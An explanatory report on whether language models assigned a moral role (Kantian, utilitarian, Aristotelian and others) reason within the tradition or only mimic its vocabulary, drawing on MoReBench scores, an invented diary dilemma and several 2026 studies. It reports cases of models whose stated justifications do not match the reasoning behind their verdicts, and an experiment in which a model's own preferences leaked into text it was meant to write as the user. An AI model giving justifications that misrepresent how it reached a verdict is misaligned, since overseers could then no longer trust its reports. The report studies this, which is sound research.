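# Do role-assigned language models reason from inside a moral tradition or imitate its surface?

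## What it would mean to reason from inside a moral tradition

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of human writing, then train it further to hold conversations and follow instructions. Role assignment, which some researchers call persona conditioning, means telling the model to answer as someone in particular, such as a Kantian, a utilitarian, a jurist of an Islamic school of law or a historical figure. This instruction usually goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins.

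A model assigned a moral role usually sounds right. In a Kantian role it writes about duty and about treating persons as ends, and in a utilitarian role it writes about total welfare. Its verdicts might follow from Kantian or utilitarian premises, or they might come from habits it picked up while being trained as a helpful assistant and only be phrased in the tradition's terms. The two are hard to tell apart on familiar cases, because plenty of Kantians have already written down what a Kantian should say about lying to a murderer at the door. The difference would show up on cases that nobody has written about.

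In this report, a moral tradition is a body of principles, exemplary cases and accepted ways of arguing that its adherents share and develop. An ethical framework is narrower, a normative theory stated as principles, such as Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism.

### How a model takes on a role

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. The surrounding software uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A role instruction is part of that text, so it changes the input to the prediction but not the model's parameters.

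Telling a model to "answer as a Kantian" is enough to change its voice, because its training text comes from a huge number of authors who disagree with one another. A sentence about a broken promise continues differently in a Kantian's essay, a sermon and an advice column. To predict all three well, a model must be sensitive to clues about who is writing, and the instruction is a very strong clue.

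*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots as playing characters. In this account, the opening prompt describes a character, and the most plausible continuation is whatever someone who fits that description would write. The model draws its characters from the novels, biographies, interviews and news reports in its training text. A character can change during a conversation, since every turn adds to the description or overwrites some of it.

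They then qualify the comparison to acting. An actor studies one character in advance, whereas a model keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, and the range narrows as the text grows. In their example, a game of 20 questions, a model asked to think of an object doesn't settle on one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier answers, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits.

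A model in a Kantian role may have no settled Kantian view of promises, only a set of possible continuations that would all pass as Kantian. If so, we learn little from one answer, and a tester has to ask the same question many times.

Shanahan and colleagues also think it makes little sense to say that the model literally has beliefs, though the character it produces can have them in the way a character in a play does. They were writing about base models, which have been through only the first phase of training, and said it was unclear how far their account applies to models trained further.

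Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many personas during pre-training, when it learns to predict text. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant. They do not claim the idea is original. They illustrate what pre-training teaches with a short story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. On this view, the Assistant that users talk to is the same general kind of character as David, and a prompt conditions the model on one character or another.

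Marks and colleagues also give what is probably the best reason to expect a role to change more than a model's vocabulary. A model given "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution can't reliably predict the rest without some version of the multiplication algorithm. By the same logic, predicting how a competent Kantian would finish an argument about an unfamiliar case should require something that functions like Kantian inference. But training pushes a model to learn this only where the text requires it, and a lot of writing that mentions Kant consists of summaries and essays on stock examples. A model could predict much of that quite well from the phrases alone. Marks and colleagues also point out that a character in a story may say that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know any better. Similarly, a model that reasons badly as a Kantian may still be playing one but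 lack the ability to do it well.

They are unsure whether personas explain everything an AI assistant does. At one end of the views they describe, the underlying model has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is a neutral simulation engine and all the goals belong to the characters. One of their experiments bears on role assignment. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a human user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a harmless exercise about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model stayed near even odds across many variants of the setup. So the Assistant's preferences showed up in text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. The experiment didn't ask the model to play a Kantian, but the same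 kind of leakage could let the default assistant's preferences decide the verdict in an assigned role, with the role changing only the wording.

### Vocabulary, inference and belief

Suppose a role does change what a model writes. The change could go to quite different depths.

Assigning a model a role within a moral tradition could change only its vocabulary, so that the answer uses the tradition's typical words and topics while something else determines the verdict. This would be surface imitation. The role could also change the model's inference, so that it reaches a verdict on a new case from the tradition's own premises, by steps that adherents would accept. Or it could change the model's beliefs, so that the model itself comes to represent the tradition's claims as true, beyond what it writes in the role. Researchers look for this last change, called internalisation, with probes that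 read a model's internal states.

None of these guarantees the others. Someone can work out what a Kantian would conclude without using any of Kant's terms, and can reason correctly within a tradition while rejecting all of it.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that a living tradition is an argument that runs over generations and is partly about what the tradition is for. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) he went further and argued that there is no neutral standard of practical reasoning outside all traditions, and that each has its own account of what counts as a good reason, which authorities matter and which problems need solving. If he is right, a tester has to score a Thomist's argument by standards that come from people who know the tradition, not by whether a utilitarian would find it convincing.

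MacIntyre also had a view on how an outsider gets in. One learns a rival tradition as a second first language, the way a child learns to speak, and this is different from matching sentences to occasions out of a phrase-book. Someone who has only the phrase-book gets stuck when the conversation leaves it. A real speaker can go on and say new things that other speakers recognise as right. That is very close to the distinction between surface imitation and tradition-internal inference, and it suggests the same remedy, which is to leave the phrase-book and see what happens. (MacIntyre would probably not have been satisfied with a model that passed. On his reading of Aristotle, good practical reasoning depends on a character formed by taking part in shared practices, and a language model has no such history. What a test of verdicts can look for is narrower than what he meant by belonging to a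 tradition.)

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz showed why reasoning from a tradition's point of view doesn't require believing in it. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he imagines a meat-eater at a dinner party who tells a vegetarian friend not to eat a certain dish because it contains meat. The speaker doesn't consider meat a reason to avoid the dish. He is telling his friend what follows from the friend's point of view. In *The Authority of Law* (1979), Raz describes a Catholic expert in rabbinical law who advises an observant Jewish friend on it. Raz called such statements detached, and distinguished them from both a committed adherent's statements and an outsider's report that certain people hold certain views.

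Detached statements can be tested because they can be wrong. If the dish turns out to contain no meat, the meat-eater has given bad advice by vegetarian standards, and the vegetarian can say so. Similarly, a model's verdicts in a role can be right or wrong by the tradition's standards whether or not the model believes anything, so Shanahan and colleagues' scepticism about belief doesn't settle the question about inference. But Raz's examples assume a speaker who understands the point of view, so they show that inference without belief is possible, but they don't show that a given model is doing it.

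### The facsimile problem

In 2026, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether language models are morally competent. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations.

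*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the facsimile problem as the difficulty of assessing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) give the reason for this difficulty in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*: nothing in the architecture of these models guarantees that the process behind a moral answer has the same structure as the reasoning shown in it.

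Haas and colleagues want tests that a model would probably fail if it were only imitating moral reasoning. Because models have in effect memorised the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, testers need questions that no model has seen. One of theirs involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want testers to vary the wording and format of each scenario, since models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open response. They recommend changing both details that matter morally and details that don't. Lying to a spouse, for example, is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Because moral norms differ between cultures, they think the field may also need culturally specific tests, developed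 through some kind of global initiative.

Changing the details of a case is more informative when the model has been assigned a role, because which details are relevant depends on the tradition. The number of people who would gain from a broken promise matters a great deal to an act utilitarian but may not matter at all to a Kantian. The same change to a case should therefore affect the model's answer in one role but not in another.

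Few existing studies have looked for anything like this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral abilities of language models. All but one score verdicts. About half (33) also ask the model for a justification, and 27 assess how good the reasoning is. None checks whether the verdict actually rests on the justification. Only 13 test what the survey calls steerability, the ability to shift a model's moral profile at the time of use, for instance by prompting. Role assignment is one way to do this.

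Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model behaves like a reasonable agent, one that stays within the range of acceptable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. They think matching verdicts against a supposed right answer is the wrong goal, since reasonable people disagree about most hard cases. They also object that almost every test gives the model a case with the morally important facts already picked out, which they compare to doing 99% of the work for it. The same objection applies to most tests of role-assigned models, including the invented one below.

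Some newer work examines the reasoning behind a model's verdict. Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas and separated the reasoning before each verdict from the justification after it. A model judge (a language model that scores other models' output) then classified the main type of argument in each, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule. For every model whose reasoning they could score, the two types differed on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. This doesn't prove that the justifications were a sham, since people also decide by weighing consequences and then defend the decision with a rule that supports it. For two of the models, the judge also received only a summary of the reasoning, and none of the models was assigned the role of an adherent of a moral tradition. Still, this is the mismatch to worry about in such a role, because a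 model could give a Kantian justification for a verdict it reached through a different kind of reasoning.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) calls this worry "moral ventriloquism". Across 13 models of different sizes and designs, the explanations almost always used the language of the two highest stages on a six-stage scale of moral development, but in some models they didn't match the choices they were supposed to explain. The study concludes that training had taught the models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning, but acknowledges that this is an inference from correlations.

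In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that recent sceptics have overstated their evidence, partly because scoring against philosophers' checklists makes models look worse than they are. They break moral reasoning into four abilities: spotting relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing conflicting considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. Their evidence is strongest for the first two. The third is the main difficulty for a role-assigned model, because a Kantian and a utilitarian can list the same considerations and disagree only about how to weigh them.

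### Three theories and a diary

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) cover the three theories that come up most often in this research. They needed short statements of each to train models on them.

In Kantian deontology, some norms bind regardless of consequences. They are the rules that everyone could consistently adopt, and they rule out treating people merely as instruments of someone else's goals. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he can't keep. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would stop working, so he can't will his policy as a rule for everyone. A Kantian can apply the same argument to a policy of breaking sincere promises whenever that would do more good. Kantians also recognize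 a duty to help others, but it leaves room for choice about when and how, and it doesn't permit breaking a promise.

Act utilitarianism is one of the consequentialist theories, which Del Pinal and colleagues trace to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. It evaluates each act individually. An act *a* is right if no available alternative has a higher total u₁(a) + u₂(a) + … + uₙ(a), where uᵢ(a) is the welfare that person *i* would have as a result of *a*. A promise matters only through its effects on welfare, such as the disappointment or loss of trust that breaking it would cause.

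Virtue ethics, in its modern Aristotelian form, starts from the character traits that a flourishing life requires, such as honesty, temperance and justice. Rosalind Hursthouse, one of its main contemporary defenders, holds that the right act is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. Identifying that act takes practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what being honest or loyal involves in a particular situation, because no formula determines it.

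In an invented example, a prison guard has promised a dying colleague to burn the colleague's diary. Historians would value the diary, and ten people would each gain one unit of welfare if it survived. The other guards know about the promise. If he broke it, they would trust one another less, which would reduce welfare by fifty units in total. Nothing else is at stake. Three variants each change one thing. In (a), ten thousand people would benefit instead of ten. In (b), the colleague got the promise by lying that the diary held only notes on his illness, when it actually records how the prison was run, and nobody else will ever find out about the lie. In (c), the diary has a red cover instead of a blue one.

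| Role | Starting case | (a) Ten thousand benefit | (b) Promise won by deceit | (c) Red cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian | Burn it | Burn it | Free to keep it, since the promise no longer binds | Burn it |
| Act utilitarian | Burn it (10 is less than 50) | Keep it (10,000 is more than 50) | Burn it (still 10 against 50) | Burn it |
| Aristotelian | Burn it, out of loyalty | May lean towards keeping it, with no fixed threshold | Loyalty has a weaker claim, so probably keep it | Burn it |

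The entries under (b) need some defence. On the usual Kantian view, deception invalidates consent, and the guard never agreed to destroy a record of the prison. He might still burn it out of respect for the owner's wishes, but a model in the role should present that as a separate reason. For the utilitarian, the lie matters only through its consequences. If the other guards learned of it, they might not hold the broken promise against him. The harm from breaking the promise might then fall from fifty units to five, and he should keep the diary because of that reduction.

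A model would show evidence of inference if its answer changed under (b) but not (a) in a Kantian role, changed under (a) but not (b) in a utilitarian role, and did not change under (c) in either role. A single tendency of the underlying model could not produce both patterns.

If only the vocabulary has changed, the rows will be the same. For example, the model might choose to keep the diary in every cell because it leans toward preserving historical records by default, and then write about duty in one answer, welfare in another and character in the last. A shift under (c) would be even worse, because it would mean that the verdict depends on features that are irrelevant in every tradition.

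A model may also do something in between, applying a learned slogan in a way that is easy to mistake for inference. With the slogan that Kantians keep promises, it would get the whole Kantian row right except for (b), where it would wrongly favour burning the diary. The slogan that utilitarians side with the many would fail sooner, because it favours keeping the diary even when the benefit to ten people is too small to justify it. For this reason, the starting case sets ten units against fifty, and a test that only raised the numbers would be too easy.

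The Aristotelian row is a weaker test because it rules out much less. A tester would have to read the model's reasons and ask whether they explain what changed about loyalty or honesty. Even a perfect table wouldn't show whether the model believes what it says, because it could fill in every cell without accepting the tradition, just as Raz's meat-eater can advise a vegetarian about the dish without sharing the vegetarian's view.

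Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran a real experiment with similar logic, though their nine frontier models played workplace agents rather than adherents of a moral theory. In one scenario, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a leak but has orders to wait for a legal review. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario and five levels of rising stakes, and sampled every combination 100 times. Paraphrasing shouldn't change the verdict, and rising stakes may change it in only one direction, so a model that intervenes at some level of harm shouldn't stop at a higher one. No model met their conditions in all three scenarios, and with the stakes held fixed, rewording alone shifted the rate of a verdict by as much as 99 percentage points. Results from running the diary case once per cell, in one wording, could include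 noise of that size.

The prompt in the diary case can either state the fifty units or leave them out. If it states them, the utilitarian row is partly a test of subtraction. If it leaves them out, nobody knows exactly where the verdict should flip, but Libert and colleagues' one-direction rule still applies, so once the utilitarian role has switched to keeping the diary, adding beneficiaries shouldn't switch it back.

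A bad row can also mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to a child who fails a psychological test because she doesn't understand the question's wording. A model might fail the diary case because of the answer format, or because it missed who knew about the lie. A tester could check for that by asking the model, outside any role, to state the facts of the case before asking what a Kantian should do.

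## Expert rubrics for reasoning under five ethical theories

The diary case is so simple that most cells have a clear answer. Real dilemmas are messier, and two competent Kantians can disagree about them, so in *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) mainly scored the reasoning rather than the verdict. They recruited 53 people with a background in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with a doctorate, to write a rubric for each dilemma, which is a list of weighted criteria for what good reasoning should include and avoid. A second expert reviewed each rubric. A model then judges whether an answer meets each criterion, one at a time.

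The main benchmark has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 rubric criteria, which Chiu and colleagues told the experts to keep as neutral as possible between moral theories. A companion set, MoReBench-Theory, has 150 scenarios, thirty for each of five theories: Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism. For these, the experts instead received a one-paragraph definition of a theory and wrote a rubric that follows that theory alone.

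The model receives the theory's name, the same definition and the scenario, along with a request to reason and decide on the basis of the theory. This is a light form of role assignment, since the prompt describes a way of answering but no character. The prompt also supplies much of the vocabulary. The Kantian definition mentions principles that everyone could act on and treating others as ends in themselves, so a model could reuse those phrases even if its training data had never mentioned Kant. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a missing definition can't explain it.

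### Two theories about agreement

Contractualism and contractarianism have confusingly similar names, and both ground morality in what people could agree to. They differ over why people would agree.

Contractualism comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. To apply the theory, one compares the strongest complaint any individual could make against a principle allowing the act with the strongest complaint any individual could make against one forbidding it. Complaints do not add up across people. In the diary case, the dying colleague has a serious complaint against a principle that lets people break deathbed promises whenever others would benefit. Someone who would have enjoyed the diary has only a weak complaint, which gets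 no stronger if ten thousand others share it. So a Scanlonian would probably burn the diary in variant (a), as a Kantian would, but for a different reason.

Contractarianism, in the version that MoReBench uses, comes from David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Here the moral rules are those that rational, self-interested people would settle on in a hypothetical bargain. The bargainers take no interest in one another's welfare, and each starts from a position reached without making others worse off. Gauthier also had a formula for where they would settle. Say that person *i* would have bᵢ without any agreement, and could claim at most mᵢ before the others did better by walking away. If she accepts uᵢ, her relative concession is

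(mᵢ − uᵢ) / (mᵢ − bᵢ)

and rational bargainers choose the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Suppose two people can produce 100 units together, while alone the first would have 10 and the second 30. The first can claim at most 70 and the second at most 90. They settle on 40 and 60, where each gives up half of what she could have hoped to gain. The second person keeps her head start, and Gauthier thinks she should, provided she didn't get it at the other's expense. A Scanlonian would want to know whether the first person could reasonably object to dividing things up by bargaining position at all.

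In the diary case, a Gauthierian would ask whether self-interested prison guards would accept a rule that deathbed promises are binding. They probably would, since any of them might one day want such a promise. But the answer depends on what each guard has to gain and lose, and a model could easily write about "mutual agreement" without working that out. MoReBench-Theory's definition describes the bargain in words and leaves out the formula.

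### From a rubric to a score

Experts give each criterion a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), with no zero. If criterion *j* has weight pⱼ, the score is

score = 100 × Σⱼ |pⱼ| cⱼ / Σⱼ |pⱼ|

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets a criterion with a positive weight or avoids one with a negative weight, and 0 otherwise. (The equation printed in *MoReBench* has −1 in place of 0, which doesn't fit the range from 0 to 100 that Chiu and colleagues describe.)

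Here is a small invented Kantian rubric for variant (b), in which the dying colleague got the guard's promise by lying about the diary's contents. In answer A, the guard notes the lie, regrets it, insists that a promise is a promise and burns the diary. In answer B, he says in plain words that he never agreed to destroy a record of the prison, so the promise doesn't bind him and he may keep the diary.

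| Criterion | Weight | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that a sincere promise creates a duty | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Discusses treating the colleague as an end in himself | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Notes that the colleague lied about the contents | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Explains why the lie releases the guard from the promise | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| States a clear decision | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Settles the matter by the number of people who benefit | −3 | 3 | 3 |
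| Total out of 15 | | 12 (80%) | 13 (87%) |

Answer A gets the central inference and the verdict wrong, but it scores only seven percentage points below answer B because it regains some points with a remark about ends. In some cases, the instructions allow experts to include criteria that specify a verdict. If the rubric had one such criterion, weighted +3, A would score 67 and B 89. The real theory rubrics may be better than this one. The example only shows that the formula doesn't guarantee a large penalty for a failed derivation.

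A blank answer would get 3 of the 15 points here for avoiding the negative criterion. In the main benchmark, negative criteria account for about a tenth of the points, based on the published weights, so the lowest practical score is closer to 10% than to 0%.

### How the models of 2025 scored

Chiu and colleagues tested fourteen reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and two Qwen3 models. A reasoning model writes a thinking trace before its final answer, and the judge scored the two separately. The main results are for the traces.

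| Theory | Thinking traces: average (lowest to highest model) | Final answers: average (lowest to highest model) |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 (44.6 to 75.4) | 77.4 (70.4 to 81.3) |
| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 (33.3 to 79.0) | 76.0 (66.4 to 81.8) |
| Contractualism | 62.6 (41.3 to 72.0) | 73.1 (62.9 to 79.4) |
| Virtue ethics | 58.0 (27.9 to 74.7) | 73.5 (63.6 to 78.5) |
| Contractarianism | 56.7 (27.3 to 72.2) | 68.8 (55.0 to 78.3) |

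Trace scores differed clearly by theory, even after accounting for some language models being better overall (F(4, 52) = 19.71, p < 0.001). Kantian and utilitarian reasoning each scored significantly higher than virtue ethics and contractarianism in follow-up comparisons. Chiu and colleagues suggest that this is because Kantian and utilitarian ideas are more common in academic writing, or because training on human preferences indirectly favours them.

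The ranking is less solid than it looks because each theory has its own thirty scenarios and its own rubrics. Stricter contractarian rubrics or harder contractarian cases would produce the same pattern. The test's degrees of freedom are consistent with an analysis of seventy numbers, one for each model on each theory. That analysis can show that the pattern holds across models, but it can't separate the effect of a theory from the effects of its scenarios and rubrics. Running the same scenarios under all five theories would help separate them.

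*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some independent evidence that contractarianism is harder for models. Three models were told to reason within one framework throughout, and a scorer labelled the framework used at each step. Under utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, at least 95.8% of steps used the assigned framework. Under contractarianism only 81.4% did, and the framework changed in about 43% of transitions between steps. Without instructions, the models didn't use contractarianism at all. The study attributes this to the theory's probable rarity in training data and its overlap with contractualism and utilitarianism. That overlap could also confuse the scorer.

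Most of the very low trace scores came from Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 35.0 across the five theories for its thinking traces and 73.4 for its final answers. Developers of closed models tend to release only summaries of the traces, so the 35.0 may reflect how Google summarises more than how the model reasons.

The ranking also depends on whether scores are corrected for length. The two Claude models had the lowest average scores for final answers, and they also wrote by far the shortest ones, at under 3,000 characters against an average of about 5,800. Chiu and colleagues offer a corrected score, which is the original score per 1,000 characters of average answer length. This correction moves Claude Sonnet 4 from last place to first and the larger Qwen3 model from third to joint last. Neither ranking is obviously right, because a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion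 by luck, but a proper derivation also takes up space.

All of these models now have successors, but the project website of Chiu and colleagues gives no theory scores for newer models and lists its leaderboard as "coming soon". On the main benchmark, Zhu and Lazar report scores of 68.2 for GPT-5.4 and 70.9 for Claude Opus 4.6, using a sample of 100 dilemmas. The final answers of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 73.2 and 65.5 on the full public set of 500. Small changes mean little because the samples differ, but there is no sign of the large improvement one might expect from newer models.

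### What a yes/no check can detect

*MoReBench* prints one complete rubric, which comes from the theory-neutral set. In its scenario, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue for the sake of medical research although Alex, one of the climbers, shows early signs of altitude sickness. Most of the twenty criteria reward an answer for mentioning a fact or risk, such as Alex being the strongest climber (+2) or the threat to grant funding if the team turns back (+2). Only two, worth 5 of the 51 points, concern the step from the reasons to the decision. One requires an explanation of how the reasoning justifies the conclusion (+3), and the other requires the conclusion to fit the values discussed (+2).

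The labels on the criteria don't help much in finding such steps. The experts filed the point about grant funding under "logical process" and the justification of the conclusion under "helpful outcome". The models' final answers satisfied 64.9% of the logical process criteria, the lowest rate of the five categories, compared with 85.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice. Some of the logical process failures must come from answers that left out a fact rather than from weak inference.

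Other theory-neutral rubrics are on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. One concerns a news editor who is uneasy about adverts that look like articles, and it gives an answer +3 for justifying its recommendation by the trade-offs it discussed earlier. This criterion requires a connection between reasons and verdict, but the judge only returns yes or no, and an answer with "therefore" in the right place may well get a yes even if the conclusion doesn't follow.

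A theory rubric can test more than this, because a theory limits which steps are legitimate. In the diary case, an answer could meet a possible Kantian criterion such as "mentions whether everyone could adopt the guard's policy" with a single phrase. It could hardly meet "shows that if everyone broke deathbed promises when convenient, nobody would rely on them, so the policy would defeat itself" without giving the argument. But that argument closely follows Kant's own example of the false promise, so a model could adapt it from memory. A criterion about why the colleague's lie changes things would be a better test. The average scores don't show how many criteria of each kind the theory rubrics contain, and a 65.9 earned mostly through mentions would be weaker evidence of reasoning than one earned mostly through derivations.

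The theory scores also lack a baseline. Chiu and colleagues report how well an answer written under a Kantian instruction meets a Kantian rubric, but not how well the same model would have done with no theory named, or how well its Kantian answer would meet a utilitarian rubric for the same scenario. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* found that models seem to use Kantian, utilitarian and Aristotelian considerations without being prompted to, so a model could earn part of its Kantian score without the instruction.

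For 30 cases in the main benchmark, Chiu and colleagues had experts write arguments of about 500 words at three levels of quality, from that of an average middle-school pupil to that of a trained philosopher. The rubrics separated the three levels. Good arguments for opposite conclusions averaged 53 and 55, a difference well within chance, so the rubrics didn't favour one side of a dilemma. But the models' final answers averaged 72.3 on the benchmark as a whole. The models probably scored higher because they wrote longer answers and covered more points, not because they reason far better than philosophers. A score of 66 therefore doesn't mean that a model is two-thirds of the way to competent Kantian reasoning.

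The judge model is a smaller worry. Chiu and colleagues used GPT-oss-120b, an open model that costs about an eightieth as much to run as GPT-5. On an agreement measure that goes up to 100, it scored 77 against an expert's decisions, while a second expert scored 75. The judge therefore agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does, although experts themselves quite often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. This check covered the main benchmark, and judging whether an answer is properly contractarian may be harder. RAND, a policy research organisation, found average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points for rubric-based model judges in work outside ethics. Random errors would largely cancel out over the hundreds of criteria for each theory, but a tendency to accept anything that sounds Kantian would bias the scores.

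One experiment in *MoReBench* examines whether the reasoning affects the verdict, though it doesn't assign the models an ethical theory. Chiu and colleagues replaced a model's thinking trace with an expert's argument and recorded the model's decision. The three models tested changed their decision in at most about 10% of cases when the argument supported their original choice, and in 81 to 92% when it supported the opposite choice. The text in the trace clearly affects the decision, but the experts' arguments end in a recommendation, which a model could have copied without following the steps that led to it. A trace whose premises supported one choice and whose last line recommended the other would show whether the model was following the argument or copying the recommendation.

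Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, also found that a model can be good at listing considerations without being good at reasoning from them. They had 590 people compare responses from six models with responses from members of the public on twelve published dilemmas. Four of the models were better than the public at identifying morally relevant features. Only one was better at attaching reasons to those features, and only one at combining the reasons into a clear conclusion. The researchers then wrote new cases with the relevant details buried among irrelevant ones, and several models did worse than the public even at identifying what mattered. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the performance levels are out of date. The scenarios in MoReBench are closer to the published dilemmas, because they set out the conflict and end with a choice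 between two actions.

### Asking models to write the rubric

Zhu and Lazar attribute the low scores to the test. They argue that an essay on a dilemma needn't mention every relevant consideration, so leaving some out doesn't show that the writer is incompetent. In June 2026 they published a comparison in which models wrote rubrics, as the philosophers had. The judge from MoReBench then checked how much of the human rubric each model's rubric captured.

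| Model | Human rubric content captured by the model's rubric | Score of the model's ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The frontier models can evidently produce most of the considerations the philosophers wanted to see. So can the last four models in the table, which are tiny by current standards, and two of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models have enough moral knowledge. It also means that producing the right considerations is easy and is weak evidence of how well a model reasons with them. Zhu and Lazar themselves distinguish writing a rubric, which shows a model's knowledge, from writing an open answer, which shows whether it can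 organise that knowledge into an argument. On the open answers, even the best small model scores almost ten points below the weakest frontier model.

Zhu and Lazar also found that models' rubrics contained 2.26 times as many unmatched considerations as the human ones, on 100 dilemmas picked because the human rubrics seemed to have the most to add. They found that 44% of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria should be general enough to apply to most good answers. The news editor's rubric seems to break this rule by giving +2 for suggesting a campaign to educate readers about sponsored content, which plenty of good answers wouldn't include. When Zhu and Lazar revised the faulty rubrics to follow the rule, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average.

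This is a strong objection to reading the main benchmark's scores as a measure of moral incompetence. It is less clear how far it applies to MoReBench-Theory, because Zhu and Lazar re-analysed only the 500 public dilemmas with theory-neutral rubrics, not the theory subset. Some theory rubrics may well be too specific in the same way, in which case the scores for all five theories are too low. But a Kantian rubric is supposed to reward one line of argument over others, so the generality rule can't apply to it in the same form. Extra considerations don't always improve a Kantian answer either, since an answer that decides by adding up everyone's welfare has departed from Kant, however thorough it is.

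### Rebuilding arguments from an encyclopedia

An answer can earn credit on a rubric for including the right parts of an argument even if it arranges them wrongly. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested the arrangement more directly. They used a model to extract arguments, as explicit premises and conclusions, from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Experts reviewed these and removed about a third. Twelve models then had to supply either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. In most versions of the task, they were also given the relevant passage.

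One of the arguments uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user a lifetime of pleasure cut off from reality. If only pleasure and pain mattered, refusing the machine would be irrational. But refusing is not irrational, because friendship, knowledge and achievement are valuable in their own right. The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

Because models word their claims differently from the reference answer, a language model judged which claims matched. Precision P is the share of the tested model's claims that match the reference, recall R is the share of the reference claims that the model found, and the score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which runs from 0 to 1. The twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. They scored about 0.08 higher on premises than on conclusions, and Kierans and colleagues think this is because premises can be picked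 directly out of the passage, whereas a conclusion requires combining several of them.

Much of the shortfall came from the format. The first prompt asked for every conclusion that the premises support, and models often listed three to six where the reference had one. A model that lists four conclusions, one of them right, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.4. The judge also gave no credit when a model split a two-part claim into two correct halves. In a second round with five newer models, specifying how many premises to supply raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on premise recovery from 0.51 to 0.66. With the best format for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68, but these figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the formats after seeing the results. Using a single improved format for all models raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58.

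The researchers then removed the encyclopedia passage from the questions about conclusions. Scores barely fell, and some rose. GPT-5.1 went from 0.54 to 0.68 in one version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained between 0.13 and 0.27 depending on the version. Kierans and colleagues conclude that the models were reconstructing well-known arguments from memory, and that the passage sometimes led them to list extra claims. This makes sense, because a set of premises usually supports several conclusions, and without the passage there is little to indicate which one the encyclopedia gives. A model that already knows the argument, such as the experience machine, can recall the conclusion.

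Reasoning could also explain the result, though. The premises were still in the prompt, and someone who reasoned well but had never read Nozick might reach the same conclusion from them. Changing the premises would help to tell reasoning from memory. If the prompt said that refusing the machine *is* irrational and that friendship and knowledge matter only for the pleasure they bring, the old conclusion would no longer follow, and a model that still gave it would be reciting.

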